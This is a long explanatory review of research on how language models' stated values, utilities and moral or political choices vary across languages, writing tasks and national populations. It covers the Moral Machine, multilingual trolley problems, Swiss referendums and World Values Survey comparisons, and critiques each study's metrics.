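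As a baseline, Mazeika and colleagues generated random utilities and showed that these correlate poorly with the real ones. This is a low bar, because so many of the comparisons on the list are easy. Two other results in their paper are more useful. When they changed the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, GPT-4o's utilities correlated with one another at above 0.99, which suggests that noise alone lowers the correlation very little. Among the politicians they simulated with Llama, Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with Donald Trump, so the correlation can fall a long way when two sets of values conflict. If GPT-4o had switched from Sanders's politics to Trump's in Korean, the language check would probably have detected it, provided enough of the outcomes were political, but a smaller disagreement would have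 been much harder to detect.

### Five writing tasks

Models' choices also correlated highly across different tasks, but the exchange rates they implied were again unstable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompt began with a line naming the task and included an instruction after the options to reason within that task. A neutral version had no task. The models could reason at some length before choosing, though the general pattern was the same when they had to answer immediately.

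The list had 50 outcomes in six categories, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money gained or owed, animals saved, and events such as nuclear war. The list was short enough for the team to ask about all 1,225 pairs 20 times each in every context, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation (the Pearson correlation applied to positions in a ranking) of 0.96. However, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

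| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Highest exchange rate divided by lowest, median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The middle column makes the changes look larger than they are, because five contexts make ten pairs and each outcome therefore had ten chances to change rank. Between any two contexts, about 22 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly, and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

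But similar outcomes changed rank more than one would expect from the overall figure. Among outcomes about human life, the rank correlation between a model's two most different contexts averaged 0.71, compared with 0.92 for world events. For Qwen, the human-life correlation was only 0.42. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none otherwise. Anyone who tested Claude only in the neutral version would have concluded that it always ranks preventing the death higher.

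Trhlik and colleagues calculate exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They include "no change" among the outcomes, set its utility to zero, and divide one outcome's utility by another's. If saving a life in Japan has utility 2 on this scale and saving one in the United States has utility 1, the rate is 2. Under Mazeika and colleagues' method, a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5 would give a rate of exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4, for the same two utilities. So we can't infer from the figure of 2.47 that GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would vary between, say, 6 and 15.

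Dividing utilities also produces very large ratios when the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why one pair in twenty shifts by a factor of more than 155 for Mistral. The results with large sums of money in the denominator seem more trustworthy, because the utility of a gift of $1 million or $100 million should be far from that of "no change". Measured against these sums, the value of a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9 across contexts. Some variation would appear even if context made no difference, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The typical change between two particular contexts was a factor of 1.55.

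A related experiment compared the effect of context with the effect of trivial changes. The team asked which of two countries has better vibes, cooler people, a higher life expectancy and so on. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The effect of the task is therefore hard to dismiss as noise.

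It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to say, much as a speechwriter can draft a speech without sharing the client's opinions. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects. The speechwriter comparison also requires a context in which the model speaks for itself, which is hard to find. The neutral version is the obvious candidate, but it was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit, and its reasoning read like a cautious school essay. A question without a task seems to be one more context, so there is no special reason to treat the utilities fitted to its answers as the real ones.

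The study shows how much a correlation of 0.96 can hide. Because every prompt was in English, it can't tell us whether the correlations between Mazeika and colleagues' seven languages hide anything similar.

### The price of an hour in four languages

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how models trade waiting time for money in several languages. Six models each acted as an assistant to a user who had just arrived for an appointment and could get part of the price back by waiting. The model had to accept or refuse the offer for the user. The team varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 to estimate the amount at which each model would accept a 60-minute wait half the time.

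| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Switching from English to another language raised the price in every case except GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues say some increases reached two orders of magnitude, and the figures imply an increase of at least three for Llama in Chinese. The prices are in euros per hour in every language, so they can be compared without choosing a common unit of utility.

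Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities were strongly aligned across languages, but its price for an hour is 2.3 times as high in Dutch as in Chinese. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o may rank a cure for a disease far above a small refund in every language, while the size of the refund that makes up for an hour in a waiting room differs between languages.

Language may not be the cause, however. In English alone, GPT-4o's price ranged from €2.49, when the user described the situation in the first person, to €8.90, when the appointment was with a lawyer. Translation also changes the wording, and GPT-4o's prices varied no more between languages than they did within English. Llama gives better evidence of a separate effect of language. Its price in English stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 whatever the appointment, the user's sex or the style of prompt, but it refused €1,000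 in Chinese.

Cedro and colleagues doubt that the cost of living explains the differences, though it might make a Dutch speaker's hour worth more than the average English speaker's. They note that the prices don't follow the cost of living, and that Chinese prompts raised the price in four of the six models. It would also be odd to attribute a refusal of €1,000 for an hour's wait to any population. Llama and Mixtral may have misread the offer or treated it as suspicious. When the team offered money for waiting no time, most of the models rejected or undervalued the offer in at least one scenario.

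All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show similar effects. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compares answers to 18 forced-choice dilemmas in their original language and in English translation. Across eight models, the probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 on average, although the relations between the models stayed much the same. An informal test on the forum LessWrong asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models to score topics from 0 to 100 for their value to society. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality and abortion and raised them for religion, while the scores for democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. In Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer, a difference in behaviour that a forced choice would have hidden.

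### Why different models have similar utilities

If one model's exchange rates vary with language and task, it is surprising that different companies' models agree so much. Mazeika and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba and found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. They also grouped each model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities in each group differed. The differences shrank steadily with capability, with a correlation of −0.976. Because the groups overlap, the trend looks smoother and the correlation stronger than they would with separate groups, but the direction is clear enough.

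To compare two models they used cosine similarity, which treats each set of utilities as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² · Σ vᵢ² )

Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages, so it depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. For example, two models with utilities of (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) for the same three outcomes have exactly opposite preferences and a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to every utility changes neither model's preferences, but the utilities become (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11), and the similarity rises to 0.987.

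The problem disappears if each model's utilities average zero, because cosine similarity then equals the Pearson correlation. Zero is then the average utility of whichever outcomes are on the list. A zero at "no change", as in Trhlik and colleagues' study, has a clearer meaning, but it would make cosine similarity a poor measure of agreement. If most outcomes on a list are improvements, any two models that rate them as improvements will have mostly positive utilities, so their similarity will be high even if they rank those improvements differently.

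Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of the convergence, but Mazeika and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and part of the trend may come from reduced noise. If two models have identical values but half the variation in each one's fitted utilities is noise, the correlation between them will be about 0.5. If the noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, even though neither model's values have changed. Larger models answer more consistently, so their utilities should look more alike even if their values are no more similar. But less noise can't explain why they agree on contested matters such as United States policy. Shared data or similar training in how to behave seems a better explanation for that agreement.

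Trhlik and colleagues also appeal to the training text, but to explain why each model has several sets of preferences. Models learn from Reddit posts, news reports and school essays, whose writers have different values, and a task may call up the values of the corresponding writers. The two accounts are compatible, because models that learn from the same mixture of writers could end up with similar preferences within each context, and those preferences could still change between contexts. In the experiment on countries, all five models shifted in the same direction, although they come from the United States, France and China. Relative to its own average, each favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer ones more in the neutral version.

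*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairly small models from Google and Alibaba on factual questions, using a translated version of MMLU in 20 languages. A model's answers in two languages generally resembled each other more than they resembled another model's answers in the same language. Agreement across languages was higher in mathematics and science than in philosophy or sociology, so the result may not extend to values. On questions about values, two companies' models might still agree more with each other in Arabic than either agrees with its own answers in English.

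Their measure of agreement would also be useful for utilities. Two sets of answers that are each 95 per cent correct will agree most of the time just because both are usually right, and Mishra and colleagues subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With four options per question and 95 per cent accuracy in both languages, the expected agreement is about 90 per cent, so an observed agreement of 95 per cent gives a κ of only about 0.48. Preference questions have no correct answers, but easy comparisons also raise the expected agreement. Nearly everyone prefers a cure for Alzheimer's to a coffee mug, so agreement on that pair is poor evidence that two models, or two languages, share any distinctive values.

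### What a better multilingual test would measure

A more decisive test would use utilities fitted in English to predict a fresh set of choices in Arabic. Researchers would compare these predictions with those from utilities fitted in Arabic, and report the results separately for pairs of similar outcomes. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Arabic choices to predict | Utilities fitted in Arabic | Utilities fitted in English |
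|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 94% | 92% |
| Lives in different countries | 90% | 60% |

The first row suggests a single utility function and would probably come with a high correlation. The second would mean that the model has stable preferences between nationalities in each language, but that these preferences differ between languages. If both figures in the second row were near 60 per cent, the model would have no stable preferences about nationality to compare.

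Utilities fitted to a single category can predict choices with high accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits separate utilities for religions, animals, countries and policies in seven recent models. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average and 93.4 per cent of those about countries. This makes it less likely that good fits come only from mixing very different items, such as lives, money and asteroids, in one list.

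The test would need at least two independent translations in each language. If two Arabic versions differ from each other as much as either differs from the English, the difference comes from wording rather than from Arabic. Some questions should be written in Arabic and translated into English, so that English doesn't always have the advantage of being the original. Translation is unlikely to explain every difference, since *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds differences in moral judgement between languages that neither translation nor the source language can explain alone.

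Researchers should also ask for the same exchange rate in more than one way. If a model values one flat at $1,200 a month and another at $1,000, it should set the compensation for accepting the worse one at $200 a month. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a check like this on flights, flats and hotels. Six models persistently gave inconsistent answers, particularly when the type of question changed. If two types of question in English give rates that differ by a factor of three, we can learn very little about either language from a twofold difference between English and Arabic.

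For exchange rates between lives, the test should report the slope and the gap separately in each language, with margins of error. Otherwise, a weaker response to the number of lives could be mistaken for a stronger preference between nationalities. Including "no change" among the outcomes would also show whether translation turns any of them from an improvement into a loss.

Finally, the test should vary language and task together, because a model's utilities may differ more between a news article and a Reddit post in Arabic than between Arabic and English. Asking each of Trhlik and colleagues' 1,225 pairs 20 times in every combination of seven languages and five contexts would take 857,500 choices per model. That is seven times as many as they collected from each model, but modestly more than they collected in the whole utility experiment.

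## Moral dilemmas and referendum questions asked in many languages

Comparing a model's utilities in English and Arabic shows whether they are consistent across the two languages. To find out whether its Arabic answers resemble those of Arabic speakers, researchers also need people's answers to the same questions. The largest collection of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail.

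### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, using a website available in ten languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors had to choose the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were people or pets.

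Because several factors could vary at once, the team estimated how much each one changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, which amounts to saving the young about three times in four when the choice is simply between young and old. Visitors also strongly preferred saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred saving women over men.

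The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity of preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries.

The sample is huge but self-selected. It consists of people who came across the website and chose to play, and only about a fifth of them filled in the optional survey about themselves. Among those who did, no difference in age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed the direction of any preference. This is some reassurance about the direction of the preferences, but less about their strength and none about people who never visited the site. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some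 national profiles are much less reliable than others.

The results also don't show what a car ought to do. In 2017 a German government commission proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. If a model followed this rule, its answers would differ from those of most of the Moral Machine's visitors, very probably including most of the German ones.

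### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put similar dilemmas to 19 language models. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and presented the two groups in both orders. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of each model's answer, which said in effect that the car should save one of the two groups. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth examining.

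For each language, the team recorded how often a model saved people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. This gives six proportions, which they compared with the human ones:

misalignment = √( Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² )

Here pₖ is the human proportion on dimension k and qₖ is the model's. The result is 0 for a perfect match and at most √6, or about 2.45. The human data are grouped by country and the model's by language, so the team averaged the scores for countries with several languages, weighting each language by its number of speakers.

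Only three models, all versions of Llama, had an overall misalignment below 0.6. GPT-4o-mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always made the same choice on a given dimension. For example, it always saved people over pets, while some human visitors didn't.

This measure punishes a model for siding consistently with the majority. The table uses invented human proportions of a plausible size.

| | People | Model that always follows the majority | Coin toss |
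|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| More lives | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Young over old | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| High status over low | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misalignment | | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A model that chose by coin flip would score better than one that always chose what most people choose. It might also score better than Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model in the study, which scored 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The separate proportions are more informative than the overall score, and Llama's were fairly close to people's except on gender. Whether a model should reproduce the proportions in which people disagree or choose what most of them would choose depends on what the model is for. Using the formula implicitly assumes that it should reproduce the proportions.

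Jin and colleagues did find that the answers varied with language. When they grouped the languages in which Llama 3.1 70B gave similar answers, English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. The model gave animals' lives the most weight in a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. These groups have little in common with the Moral Machine's clusters, which separate Taiwan from the English-speaking countries. If Llama had learned each language's values from its speakers, we would expect a closer match.

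The human baseline is also weak for most of these languages. The Moral Machine ran in only ten languages, so for at least 97 of the 107, no visitor had answered the questions in the language used to ask the model. The "Luxembourgish" human preferences, for instance, come from people in Luxembourg who answered in another language.

The conclusions about smaller languages changed between versions of the paper. An earlier workshop version, *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (Jin, 2024), reported better alignment in English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese than in Hindi and Somali, and described this as language inequality. In the later version, most models showed no significant correlation between misalignment and a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a misalignment score of 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.51 in Hindi. But a model's ability in a language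 depends more on how much training text was available than on how many people speak it, so this result doesn't rule out weaker performance in languages with little text.

### Agreement with native judgements

*One Model, Many Morals* partly avoids the mismatch between countries and languages. Its revised version tests 13 openly available models, including recent ones from Alibaba and Google, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of its four sets of moral questions are translations. The fourth, UniMoral, has labels from native speakers of each language, who worked in that language.

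The study measures agreement with these labels by weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises a model for giving the same answer to everything.

| Language | Agreement with native labels (UniMoral) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

English had an obvious advantage on the questions from English sources, but here the answers in each language were compared with the judgements of that language's own speakers. On a set of questions labelled by Chinese annotators, the models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and they did best in Russian. Models that had absorbed each community's values would probably not produce this pattern.

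The Hindi score is so low that something other than moral disagreement may explain it. If a question has two possible answers and each is correct half the time, a model that always gives the same answer gets a weighted F1 of about 0.33. So the models may have defaulted to one answer in Hindi, or given answers that the scoring couldn't use. Hindi annotators may also have disagreed more among themselves, which would make the majority label harder to predict.

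The models' English answers agree fairly well with English speakers' judgements. This is not a reason to answer everyone as the model would in English, because nobody compared the English answers with Hindi speakers' judgements. The English answers might agree with those even less than the Hindi answers do.

The reasons the models gave varied less than their verdicts. Appeals to consequences were the most common in explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were. The study also tested whether the moral values of the people who labelled each dilemma predicted the models' choices. None did so significantly in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and concern about care and harm was not a significant predictor in any language.

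The study searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for passages that shared phrases with the model's answers. The web pages it found were mostly in the language of the answer, including 89 per cent of those for Chinese. This is to be expected, because an answer in Chinese can hardly share phrases with a page in English. But most of the Chinese, Hindi and Russian pages also came from the matching cultural region. The model evidently had local text to draw on, yet its moral reasoning remained much the same across languages.

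### Swiss votes in four languages

Swiss referendums make a better natural experiment than translated trolley problems because the government publishes an official booklet on every proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh (which has about 60,000 regular speakers), and all four language groups vote on the same proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models short summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and asked for a yes or no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 per cent of the German questions, so the main comparison covers the other eight models.

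| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
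| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

The first column ignores refusals, so a vote counts as consistent if all the answers the model gave are the same, even if it refused in some languages. This matters most for Mistral, which refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Its consistency score of 50.0 per cent would be lower if a refusal counted as a different answer. Its 82 per cent of yes votes in Romansh comes from only about 28 answers, and would drop to about 48 per cent if each refusal counted as a no.

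The score also favours models that nearly always vote the same way. Qwen and Grok both score 83.3 per cent, but Grok votes no on almost everything. If Grok voted yes as rarely as the table shows but its votes in the four languages were unrelated, they would still all match about 61 per cent of the time. For Qwen the figure is about 12 per cent. Chance therefore accounts for much less of Qwen's score than of Grok's, and Qwen's votes depend much more on the proposal.

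GPT-5.4 may have been consistent across languages because it remembered the outcomes from news reports. In German it voted with the actual majority on 97.9 per cent of the proposals. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but the comparison rests on few votes (eight each for Llama and Command A), and the set may include few or no votes held after GPT-5.4's release. He points out that memory can't explain Llama's and Mistral's inconsistency, since a remembered result would be the same in every language.

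French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, a divide the Swiss call the Röstigraben. If a model had learned each group's politics, its French and German answers should differ most on the questions where the two groups' votes differ most. Barmettler found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.23, not statistically significant). With 48 referendum questions, however, the test had only about a 55 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3. The result therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

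The form of the question also affected which parties the models' answers matched. On a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates, which the models answered only in German, their answers were closest to the positions of the left-wing parties. On the referendum questions, most models' answers were closer to the positions of centre and centre-right parties.

### Judging whether an answer is acceptable

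A multilingual model may also have to judge values in text that other people write, for instance when it moderates a forum. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, a test of this ability with 4,750 questions and answers on public issues in 14 languages. For each language, two native speakers decided whether each answer was acceptable, and a third settled disagreements.

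The criteria for an acceptable answer depend on whether the issue has a recognised norm. Where there is consensus, the answer must uphold it and not excuse harmful or illegal conduct. Where people reasonably disagree, the answer must respect local law and sensitivities and cover the main viewpoints without pushing one of them.

Ten leading models agreed with the human verdicts about 69 to 76 per cent of the time when given only a definition of acceptable values, and 74 to 83 per cent when given the annotators' detailed checklist. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap between languages without the checklist, from 57 per cent in Chinese to 83 per cent in Spanish. With the checklist, Chinese became its best language at 79 per cent, and Spanish fell to 68. The model probably scored low in Chinese at first because its own standard of acceptability differed from the Chinese annotators', and the checklist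 probably brought it closer to theirs. Poor Chinese can't explain the low score if the model judged the same items both times.

The gaps between languages don't show inconsistency, though, because each language has its own questions, and the Chinese ones may just be harder to judge. The labels also aren't wholly independent of the models being tested. When at least four of five language models objected to an answer that people had accepted, the team sent it back for review, and two of those five, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the models tested.

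### Translation, competence or values

When a model answers differently in two languages, the translation may have changed the question, the model may be less proficient in one language, or it may have learned different values from the texts in each. These causes can operate together, but each would lead to a different pattern of answers.

| Cause | After a second, independent translation | Factual questions about the dilemma | Whose answers the model's resemble |
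|---|---|---|---|
| Translation error | The difference changes or disappears | Answers fit the faulty text | No particular group's |
| Weaker competence | The difference remains | More mistakes in the weaker language | No particular group's, often a default |
| Different learned values | The difference remains | Equally good in both languages | Those of people who speak the language |

The factual questions might cover how many people die if the car swerves, or who would pay for a proposed pension. If a model gets these wrong in Romansh, its Romansh answers to the dilemma or referendum question can't be relied on to express Romansh speakers' values.

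People can also serve as a check on translation. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries, machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages, and asked three readers per version for the moral of the story. Readers of a translation agreed with one another about as much as readers of the original, so the translations don't seem to have distorted the human answers. Readers who shared a language gave only slightly more similar morals than readers who didn't. Models varied even less across languages than people did. Without the human answers for comparison, we might have mistaken the models' uniformity for a complete failure to adapt, because we wouldn't have known that people also differed little by language on this task.

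The last column of the table requires comparing each set of answers with more than one population. Suppose a model answers Swiss referendum questions in French and in German. If it has learned each group's values, its French answers should be closer to French speakers' votes than to German speakers', and its German answers should be closer to German speakers' votes. If it reads French badly, its French answers should be far from both groups' votes. A single score comparing its French answers with French speakers' votes, like the misalignment scores for trolley problems, can't distinguish these cases.

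The best design would therefore give native or official texts to the model and to people from each language group, add factual questions, repeat everything in several wordings, and compare each set of the model's answers with every group's answers. Wording also affects models' answers to trolley problems. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased dilemmas five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76 per cent of cases.

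Barmettler's study comes closest, since it has official texts and real votes from each language region, but it would need factual questions about the booklets to show whether Mistral understood the Romansh. Llama voted yes 94 per cent of the time in Italian, which is unlike any electorate. On current evidence, weaker competence and arbitrary defaults look like the main reasons for the large shifts in models such as Mistral and Llama.

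Models may learn some local values. In the informal test on LessWrong, Arabic prompts generally shifted the scores of GPT-5.4 and other models in the direction we would expect if they had picked up attitudes common in Arabic texts. GPT-5.4's consistency on Swiss votes doesn't contradict this, because the four Swiss languages are used in the same national political debate, and a yes-or-no answer hides any shift too small to change the vote.

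### Whether the answers should be the same

Some people may want a model's answers to differ between languages, though much of this research treats such differences as a fault. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States for *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. Respondents chose between two positions. The first was that language should not affect a medical answer, which should rest on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is tied to cultural identity and its ideas of illness and healing, so an answer should reflect the prevailing medical approaches in the culture of the language used.

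| Profession | Respondents | Favour the same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61.2% |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% |

Anthropologists clearly preferred adaptation in all three countries. The other two professions were divided. Among them, only German medical professionals had a statistically significant preference, with 65 per cent choosing consistency. In the United States, 57 per cent of medical professionals chose adaptation. Bui and colleagues conclude that neither approach is clearly preferable. They surveyed no patients as such, and nobody from the poorer countries where a medical chatbot might replace a doctor.

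They also gave the question to 11 language models and told them to answer as a doctor, a language technologist or an anthropologist from one of the three countries. The simulated doctors chose consistency 84 per cent of the time and showed none of the difference between countries. Developers who used such simulations to decide the matter would have wrongly concluded that there was a consensus.

The two options leave out a position that many doctors might hold, which is that answers should vary by country but not by language. Guidelines differ between countries. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, the American guideline uses a risk calculator with about ten variables, while the one for German-speaking countries adds about fifty to the basic measurements. A Spanish speaker in Texas presumably needs the American advice in Spanish, and the advice should change if she moves to Madrid,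 even though her language doesn't. Bui and colleagues accept that language is a poor stand-in for culture, but their question ties adaptation to the language used.

The Swiss votes make the case for consistency stronger, because the voters all live in the same country. Two neighbours who ask about the same pension proposal in German and in Italian will live under the same law, and it is hard to see why a model should recommend yes to one and no to the other. Questions about family duties or religious offence are different, because they don't have to lead to a common decision, and people in each community may want advice that makes sense there. X-Value's criteria roughly match this view, since they allow for local norms only where there is no consensus, but someone still has to decide which issues those are.

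Consistency alone also doesn't determine which answer a model should give. Developers could make a model's Hindi answers match its English ones, or the reverse, and the model would score 100 per cent for consistency either way. Most models work best in English, so keeping the English answers would be easier, but Hindi speakers would then get those answers whether or not they agreed with them.

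## Surveys that match a model's answers to national populations

Large surveys already record what people in many countries think, so researchers don't have to collect human answers for each new test of a model. In the most recent wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers questioned 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked multiple-choice questions about religion, politics, social norms and the economy. The samples represent each country's population, unlike the Moral Machine's visitors, who chose to take part. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's.

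### Measuring the distance

Suppose the question is "How important is religion in your life?" and people in two countries answer as follows. The model's row gives the probability it assigns to each option. All the numbers are invented.

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.83 |
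| Model | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | |

The last column uses a measure from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*:

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total movement that turns one row into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. We calculate it from the running totals of the shares, added from left to right. After the first, second and third options, these are 10, 30 and 60 per cent for country B and 0, 20 and 90 per cent for the model. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to a W of 0.5, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A researcher repeats this for every question and averages the results.

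Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because the answer options have an order. If everyone in a country answers "very", a model that answers "rather" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that only counted mismatches would score both the same.

As with the trolley-problem scores, random answers can score well. A respondent that picks among four options at random scores 0.78 with country A and 0.83 with country B, at least as high as the model's score in both cases.

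### Early results

Santurkar and colleagues applied the measure to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. All nine matched some groups poorly, including Mormons, widowed people and those over 65. The models' political leanings also varied by topic. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was generally liberal but expressed conservative views on religion.

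Some of the differences in score probably come from how widely a model spreads its probabilities across the answer options. Ada, an early OpenAI model trained only on internet text, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. The more advanced text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Its answers tended to reflect only a group's dominant view, to the point of giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. Ada probably scored higher because its spread-out probabilities resembled the answers of a divided population, rather than because it understood Americans better.

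Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the comparison international by putting 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's cross-national polls to one Anthropic model. Their similarity measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares the model's distribution of answers with a country's option by option and ignores the order of the options. When asked in English, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

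The team then had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. Asking the questions in these languages didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of the people who speak them. Even in Russian, the model's answers were more like Americans' than Russians'.

Naming a country in the question had more effect. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model's answers became closest to Russians' overall, but the model exaggerated. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer less than 1 per cent of the time by default, and 74 per cent when asked about a Russian. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which looks more like a stereotype than knowledge of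 what Russians tell interviewers.

Atari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Which Humans?* (2023) using psychological tests. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the models' answers were outliers in the cross-cultural data and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

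### Finland on the map

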